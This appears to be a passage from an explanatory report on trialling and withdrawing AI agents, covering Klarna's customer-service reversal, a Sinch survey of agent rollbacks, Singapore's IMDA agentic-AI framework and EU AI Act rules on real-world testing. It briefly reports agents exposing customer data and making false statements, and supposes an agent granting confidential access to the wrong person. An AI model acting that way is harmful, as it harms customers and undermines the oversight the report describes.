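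Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course more slowly. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant continued to handle most chats. The new recruits presumably had to learn things their predecessors already knew.

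The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how organisations can gradually lose skills when they use agents. Agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that teach new staff the job. If an agent later fails, there may be nobody left who can do the work by hand, and turning the agent off is then no longer safe. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough practice to keep them.

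The most direct protection is to keep the staff until the agent has worked at full scale for some time, but this is expensive. If each of 45 employees costs a hypothetical A$7,000 a month, keeping them all for three more months costs A$945,000. A company should include that in the cost of the trial, because it can't fully roll back the change without those people.

It is hard to know how often companies withdraw agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a Sinch-commissioned survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, in which 74 per cent said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent because of governance failures. The main reasons were exposure of customers' data (31 per cent), false statements or risks to the brand (22 per cent) and a lack of auditability (16 per cent).

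The 74 per cent figure comes from Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, and its product chief used the results to argue that such infrastructure should do more of the safety work. The figure also does not distinguish between a rollback that lasted an hour and a permanent closure.

The share was higher, at 81 per cent, among companies that said their guardrails were fully mature. Sinch thinks these companies notice failures sooner, which is plausible. They may also run more agents, or have built their guardrails after an earlier failure. A high rate of withdrawal is not necessarily bad, since the purpose of a safe-to-fail trial is to withdraw an agent before it does much damage. Readers could judge whether that happened only if Sinch reported how much harm the agents did before they were withdrawn.

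### Singapore's guidance on agents

IMDA published the current version of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June. The framework offers companies advice on good practice and treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine an agent's risk.

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. It prefers limits built into the software over instructions in a prompt. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also suggests recording how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they answer, because very few rejections or very fast answers may mean they have stopped reading the requests. Amazon could use both measures to test Brandwine's claim about tired approvers.

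For gradual releases, IMDA suggests limiting the users, tools and systems that an agent can reach. Limits on tools and systems also reduce how much damage an agent can do in any one case, which limiting it to a small share of cases does not. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, followed this approach with coding agents from October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without Model Context Protocol connections to other software. It is now extending access to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. GovTech used the first phase to build central logging and other controls for the second, but its published account gives no criteria that the first phase had to meet before the second began.

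Another of IMDA's examples shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of internal IT request by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent and does not handle the rest.

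Dayos classes every action in the largest group as reversible, but that group includes requests for access. If the agent lets the wrong person into a confidential folder, an engineer can withdraw the access but can't undo the disclosure. The user confirms each action, but that gives little protection if the user is the person who shouldn't have access. A reviewer audits a selection of these decisions only every two weeks, so t in the loss model could be 336 hours or more.

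IMDA asks companies to tell people from the start that they are dealing with an agent, and to give them a human contact for complaints. It recommends getting consent to use personal data where necessary, but does not recommend asking people whether they want to take part in a trial.

### Consent under the EU's AI Act

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act requires consent for some trials. It covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market, in fields such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that manages staff, like Luna in San Francisco, could fall under Article 60 if it were tested in Europe, but most agents that handle refunds or invoices probably would not.

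WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists the conditions. The company must submit a test plan to the national regulator. If the regulator does not respond within 30 days, the test can be considered approved, unless national law says otherwise. Participants must give free and informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company is liable for any damage. It must report serious incidents, suspend the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately, and have a procedure for recalling the system.

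A test may last six months and may be extended once for another six. This limits how long people are exposed to an unproven system, but it also limits the evidence. The company with 40 server failures a day would need about two years, twice the maximum, to show that serious failures are no more common than one in 10,000.

The reversibility condition is strict. In a trial like Utah's, it would probably allow phase one, in which a physician approves each renewal first, but rule out phase two, in which the review comes afterwards. Article 60 did not originally cover AI in medical devices, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to high-risk AI in many regulated products, without replacing other laws on testing those products.

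Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. However, the EU has postponed the general duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a company seems to face stricter conditions under the Act for testing a hiring agent than for selling one, so it has little reason to test under Article 60.

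Companies will also be able to run real-world tests inside regulatory sandboxes, as in Utah. Member states should set these up by 2 August 2027, according to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). Completing a sandbox project will not count as official approval to sell the product.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles and aircraft. Their rules must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, human oversight and the time limit, but need not include the condition on reversibility. This is understandable, since nobody can reverse a collision between a car and a lorry. Regulators will therefore have to rely on fail-safe design and the general requirement to protect health and safety.

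Consent also covers only some of the people at risk. The Act defines a test subject as someone who participates in the test. If an ambulance is stuck behind a driverless taxi, the patient inside cannot agree to take part the way the taxi's passenger can.
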